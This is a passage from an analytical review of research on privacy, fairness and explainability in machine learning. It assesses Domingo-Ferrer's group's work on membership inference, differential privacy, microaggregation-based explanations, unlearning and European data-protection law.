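Hajian's method searches for a generalisation that achieves k-anonymity and also keeps discrimination below a limit. One measure of discrimination is the ratio of the two groups' refusal rates, here 52 to 28, or about 1.9, well above a limit of 1.2. Often several generalisations give the same k-anonymity, so the publisher can choose one that also meets the limit. This helps explain why Hajian found that protecting against both risks damaged the data no more, or only slightly more, than protecting privacy alone. However, the results are about published data and the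 rules and classifiers learned from them, and may not carry over to the training of large neural networks.

Data cleaned in this way are better for training a new model, but an auditor who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the bank had never discriminated.

*Discrimination- and privacy-aware patterns* (Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to frequent patterns, which are combinations of attributes that many records share. Even the counts of these patterns can expose people. If 500 records contain "clerk, lives in Reus" and 498 contain "clerk, lives in Reus, repaid the loan", a reader can subtract to find that two clerks in Reus did not repay. The method alters such counts until they no longer expose small groups or support discriminatory rules.

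Hajian and colleagues tried both k-anonymity and differential privacy, and found that k-anonymity balanced protection and data quality better. This fits Domingo-Ferrer's later preference for the older techniques. But the two forms of protection aren't equivalent, because k-anonymity does not limit what an attacker with outside knowledge can learn, and so it can distort the data less.

Privacy and fairness can also support each other directly. Salas-Piñón, Megías and Missier (2023), in *Fair and Private Data Preprocessing through Microaggregation*, point out that hiding a sensitive attribute might also stop a classifier from using it in a biased rule. But, as with the Apple Card, checking for bias still requires that attribute. Secure multiparty computation can get around this by calculating rejection rates by ethnicity without revealing any individual applicant's ethnicity.

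### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy gives everyone the same guarantee, but the noise it adds distorts statistics about small groups more. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 will typically change a count of 1,000 by about 1% and a count of 20 by about 50%.

Limiting each record's influence during training adds to the problem. If the model already handles the majority well, another majority record might pull the parameters by only 0.5, while a record from a minority group it handles badly might pull them by 4. A limit of 1 leaves the majority record's influence unchanged but cuts the minority record's by three quarters, and the noise then obscures part of what remains.

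Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose finding Strobel and Shokri cite, observed this effect in practice. When they trained a model to recognise gender from photographs of faces, differential privacy lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. This supports Domingo-Ferrer's case against adding heavy noise.

But his preferred techniques can also treat small groups worse. If a minority has two members and *k* is 3, microaggregation has to combine them with someone from the majority, and publishing the average hides what distinguished them. Suppression can remove them from the data entirely. A fair comparison would measure accuracy for each group under both kinds of protection, at a similar level of actual privacy.

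Measures for fairness can in turn weaken privacy, as in the law school experiment that Strobel and Shokri report.

### What explanations give away

A bank that refuses a loan could explain the decision by showing the applicant the most similar past case. This explanation would be easy to understand but would disclose another customer's record. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through yes-or-no questions, can also disclose a customer's information, though less visibly. If only one past customer was a 52-year-old baker with three children, a branch for such people reveals what happened to that customer.

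Explanations that only score the importance of each attribute can leak too. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed that an attacker can use such scores for membership inference. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, warn that explanations can expose both the training data and any further data used to produce the explanations. A common way to explain a decision is to fit a simple formula to the model's decisions about people similar to the applicant. If there are only a few such people, each one noticeably affects the formula.

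As a remedy, Patel and colleagues add noise while fitting the formula, using the smallest privacy budget that still gives an accurate explanation. The budget matters because a bank has to explain many decisions, and each explanation that draws on the same records uses up more of it.

Protecting the model itself can also make it harder to explain. In *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, Oliveira, Ferreira and Riker (2026) chose decision trees for federated learning because people can follow them more easily than neural networks. They found that adding differential privacy harmed explainability, which they assessed with two standard measures of how much each attribute contributes to predictions.

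### Explanations from groups of similar people

In *Machine learning explainability via microaggregation and shallow decision trees*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) again use microaggregation, this time to explain a neural network with many small decision trees, each trained on one group of similar records.

For example, if six past applicants have incomes of 20, 22, 24, 50, 53 and 56 thousand euros, microaggregation with *k* = 3 groups the three lowest incomes together and the three highest together, with averages of 22 and 53. A new applicant who earns 23 thousand receives the decision, the average of the nearest group (22) and the tree for that group. The average represents three people equally, so it doesn't single anyone out. With *k* = 6, all six applicants form one group, and its average of 37.5 hides each person better but isn't close to anyone's income.

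In real data the groups are much larger. Raising *k* gives more privacy and an explanation that applies to more people, but the tree usually needs more questions to cover a more varied group. The 2020 method limits the depth of the trees to keep them readable. But a shallow tree for a large group has to leave out detail, so its predictions may differ from those of the network it is meant to explain.

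The group's first experiments used 20,000 artificial records for training and did not limit the depth of the trees. A single tree for all the records had 2,935 nodes, too many for anyone to follow. Trees for sets of up to 200 records had well under 100 nodes, although the group considers 10 or 20 the ideal maximum. These local trees agreed with the neural network on about 90% of decisions, and the size of the sets made little difference to accuracy.

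Agreement rose to as much as 97% when the system could choose, from the trees of the three nearest groups, one that matched the network's decision. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the system picks the tree for giving the desired answer. An applicant may therefore receive an explanation from a less similar group's tree even though the nearest tree would have approved the loan.

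The privacy protection also has a gap. K-anonymity covers the group's average, but the system trains the tree on the original records, so one of its branches may still describe a single person. When everyone in a group has the same outcome, as happened in many of the smaller groups, the tree consists of that single outcome. Anyone who knows that a neighbour belongs to the group then learns the neighbour's outcome. Choosing groups by similarity alone does not prevent this, though Domingo-Ferrer's own advice to ensure that similar people have varied confidential values would. The first experiments measured accuracy, agreement and tree size, but did not include an attack on the explanations.

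In 2019 the group also proposed that the people affected by a model's decisions work together to explain it. They pool information about how it classified them, in a way that protects their privacy, and derive a set of rules that approximates the model. The company doesn't have to publish its code or training data, which it may regard as trade secrets, and the rules can reveal possible discrimination. The approach works only if enough people take part, and they see only the kinds of cases they represent. Haffar, Jebreel and colleagues, also from the group, have a related idea in which users of a commercial model generate their own explanations so they don't depend on the provider's.

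Domingo-Ferrer has contributed less on leakage through explanations than on privacy and poisoning. Other researchers showed how explanations leak information. His group designed ways to limit the leakage but provided much less evidence of how well those designs withstand attacks.

### Explanations that expose attacks and bias

The group has stronger results on how explanations can help meet other requirements. In *Explaining misclassification and attacks in deep learning via random forests*, Haffar, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2020) used sets of small decision trees to identify which attributes led to a model's mistakes. They report high accuracy in detecting and explaining errors in federated models that had been attacked. A server could use this method to investigate a model that behaves oddly, even if it can't see which client caused the problem.

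Explanations can also uncover unfairness. In Khandpur Singh's thesis, a chapter based on joint work with Haffar, Domingo-Ferrer and Jebreel does this with counterfactual examples, which show what would have to change for a model to decide differently. The method finds the attribute with the most influence on a decision and alters it until the decision changes. If that attribute is a protected one such as sex, the model is probably biased.

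To test the method, they trained one model on the census data and another on a copy in which they had changed the incomes of 45% of black women to low and 45% of black men to high. Among roughly 9,000 test records, changing the person's sex flipped the biased model's decision 1,637 times and the ordinary model's 12 times. For a black man whom both models classed as a high earner, the ordinary model's decision flipped when his education level dropped from 13 to 9, and the biased model's flipped when "male" became "female".

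In a similar test with photographs, they trained a model to mistake dark-skinned women for men. The counterfactual images had lighter skin and blond hair, which made the bias easy to see. But the bias in both tests was extreme. The census model's accuracy on the targeted group fell from 81.9% to 0.5%, a drop that an ordinary comparison of accuracy by group would also have revealed. The method looks for changes to protected attributes, so it could miss a model that discriminates indirectly, for instance by penalising a job that mostly women do.

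## How much privacy protection a trained model needs

Several of the conflicts above arise because a privacy defence, such as noise or secure aggregation, interferes with another goal. Domingo-Ferrer argues that the most burdensome defences are often unnecessary for a trained model that outsiders can only query. He relies on an experiment that compared differential privacy with ordinary remedies for overfitting, and on a review of how well membership inference works.

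### Noise compared with ordinary remedies

Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues ran the experiment in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022). They trained classifiers on Adult (census data), MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For the photographs they also tried transfer learning, taking a network already trained on public images and training only its last layers on the private data. They then attacked each model with the standard tools in the TensorFlow Privacy library.

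They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members the attack correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

The ordinary remedies were dropout, which randomly disables connections during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. The table gives accuracy followed by the attacker's advantage:

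| Data set | No protection | Ordinary remedies | Differential privacy, ε = 1 | Differential privacy, ε ≈ 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.4% / 0.131 | 84.5% / 0.085 | 80.9% / 0.082 | 82.8% / 0.079 |
| Digits | 98.1% / 0.577 | 98.4% / 0.188 | 90.9% / 0.153 | 93.4% / 0.188 |
| Photographs | 67.4% / 0.642 | 71.8% / 0.099 | 37.8% / 0.10 | 49.9% / 0.10 |
| Photographs, transfer learning | 85.2% / 0.467 | 84.3% / 0.132 | 79.1% / 0.16 | 83.8% / 0.128 |

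The ordinary remedies cut the attacker's advantage by 35%, 67%, 84% and 71%. Accuracy rose in the first three cases and fell by less than a point in the fourth. Differential privacy reduced the advantage by similar amounts, but it always lowered accuracy and made training 15 to 40 times slower.

Domingo-Ferrer's warning about two-digit drops in accuracy fits only one of these four cases. At an epsilon of 1, the photograph model trained from scratch lost 30 points, while the others lost between 3.5 and 7. (Seven points can still matter, since the digit model's error rate rose from 2% to 9%.)

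Results that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues collected from other researchers vary just as much. In federated learning on digits, an epsilon of 8 lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% with 100 dissimilar clients, but only from 99% to 96% with 10,000. A small group of hospitals would therefore lose far more accuracy from the noise than a phone company would. In his lecture, Domingo-Ferrer said that very large groups of clients need no real protection, because each client is hidden among the others. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly concluded that, for complex tasks, settings that preserve accuracy give little effective privacy.

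Oddly, the table shows that the attacker did about equally well at an epsilon of 1 and at 480. Perhaps a little noise is enough to stop realistic attacks, or perhaps the attack was too crude to reveal the difference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The theoretical limit on an attacker's advantage that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite, exp(ε) − 1, does not help in choosing a budget either. It passes 1, the highest possible advantage, at an epsilon of about 0.7, so it would make even their recommended budget of 1 look worthless. The guarantee also limits the ratio of correct to false identifications. That limit is more informative, and it supports their preference for a budget of 1 over 8.

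Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give reasons to suspect that the attack was too weak. They re-examined five other defences that lack formal guarantees, adapting a strong attack to each one and targeting the most exposed records. They found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had suggested.

Aerni and colleagues also tuned differentially private training for accuracy, using so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. The resulting model reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and protected records better than all five defences. The noisy model of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues reached only 50% at its loosest privacy setting, so their small network and limited tuning may account for much of the accuracy loss they attribute to noise. But Aerni and colleagues didn't test dropout or L2 regularisation,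 so those remedies still haven't been compared with well-tuned noise.

### Five conditions for a dangerous attack

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, approach the question from the attacker's side. They list five conditions that an attack on a classifier must meet to be a real threat:

- C0: the training data cover a whole population, people who look alike to the attacker share the same confidential value, and the attacker's assumed knowledge is plausible.
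- C1: the model isn't overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most ten points higher than on new data.
- C2: the model is competitive, with accuracy within 5% of the best known result.
- C3: the attack flags almost no non-members, and at least 95% of the people it flags are members even when only a tenth of the candidates are.
- C4: the attack is affordable, which in practice means training at most one extra model.

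They applied these conditions to 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and data set. Among the combinations with enough information to judge, only 10 of 37 used a model that was not overfitted, and 12 of 50 used a competitive one. Sixteen of the 61 gave reliable inferences, though about ten others lacked the information to judge. Eight of the 13 attacks required too much computation.

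No attack met all of C1 to C4. One attack on MNIST met the first three, but it needed 50 extra models and identified a single member.

C3 depends on how common members are among the people the attacker considers. If *p* is their share, TPR the share of members the attack flags and FPR the share of non-members it flags, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

In one test on purchase records, an attack correctly flagged 4.1% of training-set members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. Among 10,000 candidates, half of them members, it would flag 205 members and five non-members, for a precision of about 98%. If only 1,000 were members, it would flag 41 members and nine non-members, and precision would fall to 82%. Researchers usually assume that half the candidates are members, although one in ten is more realistic.

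An attack with 82% precision fails C3, even though it raises the probability that a flagged person was in the data from 10% to 82%. That is a lot to learn if the data came from an addiction clinic. Jebreel and colleagues themselves say that an effective attack should significantly shift the attacker's belief. They answer that the person can still deny an uncertain inference. Deniability would help a defendant in court, where the accuser needs proof, but not a job applicant whom an employer quietly turns down.

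Precision is also an average over everyone the attack flags. A few of the 41 correct guesses might be about people with unusual records, about whom the attacker could be nearly certain.

To show how averages can hide a leak, Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With 25,000 people in the data, this raises the overall TPR by only 0.004 percentage points, although that person has no privacy. The attacker's advantage measured in the 2022 experiment would not expose such a leak, but C3 would, because an attacker who flagged only that person would always be right.

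### The membership paradox

Jebreel and colleagues make another argument, which doesn't depend on how good the attack is. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* illustrates it with an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, a record that matches what Alice knows about Neil may belong to someone else like him. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knows that Neil is in them. Membership is therefore either deniable or obvious, which Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox.

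With complete data, Alice might still try to infer Neil's income. But if several people match what she knows about him and their incomes differ, she can't tell which income is his. Domingo-Ferrer therefore recommends training on a sample or, as he usually advises, making sure that confidential values vary among people who match. Both measures address only the records at risk.

The paradox depends on which population the data are supposed to cover. A model trained on every HIV patient in a region covers that population completely, yet Neil's neighbours don't know whether he belongs to it. If they found his record in the training data, they would learn that he has HIV.

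Sampling doesn't guarantee deniability either. If Alice knows that Neil is the only 52-year-old baker with three children in town, a matching record is his even when the data cover only a tenth of the town. An employer or a former spouse may well know that much about him. Domingo-Ferrer could reply that few attackers do, which is probably right for strangers.

### Testing a strong attack on better models

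C1 and C2 describe the model under attack, which researchers choose. If they chose a badly overfitted one, their results don't show how the attack would do against a better one. Of the 37 combinations that Jebreel and colleagues could assess for overfitting, 30 failed C1, C2 or both. Those failures are good reason to doubt the published success rates, but they don't mean that the attacks would fail on good models.

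The group has since done the missing test for one strong attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many imitations of the target model, known as shadow models, half with a given record and half without it. If the target's confidence about the record looks more like that of the shadow models trained with it, the attacker concludes that the record was in the target's training data.

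Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, written with Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer, gave the attacker 256 shadow models. Earlier tests had let the attacker set the threshold for flagging a record by using the target's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Here the attacker had to set it from the shadow models. These are the results for the most precise of the attack's four versions, in percent:

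| Model | Accuracy | Members identified | Precision if a tenth are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, ordinary training | 94.9 | 0.52 | 98.8 |
| Purchases, with remedies for overfitting | 93.2 | 0.02 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.6 | 3.99 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with remedies | 94.1 | 0.64 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, with remedies and transfer learning | 97.0 | 0.08 | 83.5 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 98.7 | 0.03 | 71.8 |
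| Traffic signs, with remedies and transfer learning | 98.9 | 0.02 | 62.5 |

The test largely supports Domingo-Ferrer. Remedies for overfitting made the attack find far fewer members, at little or no cost in accuracy, and the traffic-sign models gave away almost nothing. (On a fourth data set, CIFAR-100, no model came near the best known accuracy.)

However, the attack in the first row met C1, C2 and C3, which is a problem for the review. The gap between the purchase model's training and test accuracy was under five points, the model's accuracy exceeded the 90% that the review treats as the best known result, and the attack's precision was 98.8%, well above the required 95%. The attack was also precise enough against the CIFAR-10 model with remedies, which missed the accuracy threshold in C2 by less than half a point. In both cases the attack found fewer than one member in a hundred, but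 the attacker could be fairly sure about those it found.

The remaining condition, C4, concerns how much computation an attack needs. Training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, or seven minutes each, and an attacker can reuse them against every record in the data set. Jebreel and colleagues classify any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, even if the models take 14 minutes to train. For small models, this condition offers little protection against an insurer or a determined criminal. It offers more for large language models, because training even one copy costs a great deal.

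Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the attack often flags different people when the model is retrained. About half of the flagged records were the same in two runs with identical settings, and only 7.6% were the same across 12 runs. A single test is therefore a poor guide to which people need protection. But as they point out, this variation doesn't make any particular released model safe, and a company usually releases just one.

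Their advice is more cautious than the 2025 concept paper's. They say the remedies may fail when data are scarce or some groups are small, and that combining testing with formal guarantees gives the strongest protection in those cases. They leave attacks designed to get around the remedies to future work.

### Inferring properties and reconstructing records

Domingo-Ferrer worries less about the two other main kinds of attack. One of them, property inference, reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as whether most photographs in it show white men. Except in the federated learning cases he identifies, this doesn't expose any particular person, and he considers it more useful for checking fairness than for invading privacy.

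In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the training records themselves. The attacker could test every possible record for membership in the training data, but the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. Domingo-Ferrer compares finding an item with 64 bits of information to guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key. Other methods require access to the training updates, so outsiders can't use them. An attacker who produces a plausible face or record also can't easily confirm that it was in the training data.

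The comparison with a key works only if the attacker guesses blindly. A language model that has memorised a nine-digit phone number can output it one digit at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to try a billion numbers.

### Language models that repeat their training text

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from the language model GPT-2, using only the model's output. Some contained names and phone numbers. In an earlier paper, which Domingo-Ferrer quotes at length, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation starts early in training and survives dropout. Only differential privacy eliminated it, with some loss of accuracy.

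Domingo-Ferrer responds that the researchers didn't look for the best settings of the ordinary remedies, and that they tested random sequences planted in the training text, which are easy to detect because they stand out. But people with unusual records stand out too, and he says in the same paper that such records are more sensitive.

Research on membership inference supports him better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to run the LiRA attack against language models with up to a billion parameters. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a random member above a random non-member, where guessing gives 0.5. When the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the score stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. The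 attack was stronger when training repeated the data. Against a small model, it scored 0.62 after one pass over the data and 0.74 after two passes over half as much.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well membership inference works on a text and how easily an attacker can extract that text. A weak result for membership inference therefore isn't good evidence that a language model won't repeat someone's phone number. Jebreel and colleagues limit their conclusions to classifiers and accept that generative models have leaked training data. The 2025 concept paper covers both kinds of model, and its reassuring conclusion is broader.

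Domingo-Ferrer grants that language models are far more vulnerable to membership inference on fine-tuning data, which is used in a later, smaller round of training to adapt a model to a task. This is a large exception, because a hospital or law firm would typically use fine-tuning to adapt a model to its own confidential files.

In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy at an epsilon of 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The formal guarantee applies to stretches of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a fact that appears in many documents gets weaker protection.

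### Forgetting a record that a ledger keeps

Unlearning can reveal the record it is meant to remove. Suppose a model is just the average income of ten people, €30,000. One person asks to be forgotten, and the average of the remaining nine is €28,000. Anyone who has both averages can calculate that the person who was removed earned €48,000 (10 × 30,000 − 9 × 28,000).

Domingo-Ferrer accepts that such attacks can succeed against simple models, but notes that researchers judge success by comparing the result with the true record, which an attacker wouldn't have. In the example, the attacker doesn't need the true record because the arithmetic has only one possible answer. With a large neural network, the attacker would be much less certain of the result.

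If a federated system records each update on a blockchain so that everyone can check the training, old versions of the model remain permanently available, even after someone's data has been removed from the current model. Domingo-Ferrer raised this conflict in his 2026 keynote. His doubts about attacks on finished models don't resolve it, because the blockchain also holds the updates, which he agrees can leak data. Storing only short fingerprints of the updates on the blockchain would help if the participants also deleted the updates.

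### European law

Domingo-Ferrer's claim that European rules treat releasing a model much like releasing its training data is too broad. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, regulators already have to consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology. Jebreel and colleagues cite this passage to justify C4.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied that test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data contains personal data. They can consider, among other things, how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. Domingo-Ferrer's concept paper, written in 2025, doesn't cite the opinion.

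The opinion still sets a demanding standard, under which a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A developer could use tests like the group's to argue that a well-trained traffic-sign classifier qualifies. But the opinion expressly covers probabilistic extraction, so the developer couldn't argue that an inference is harmless unless it is certain.
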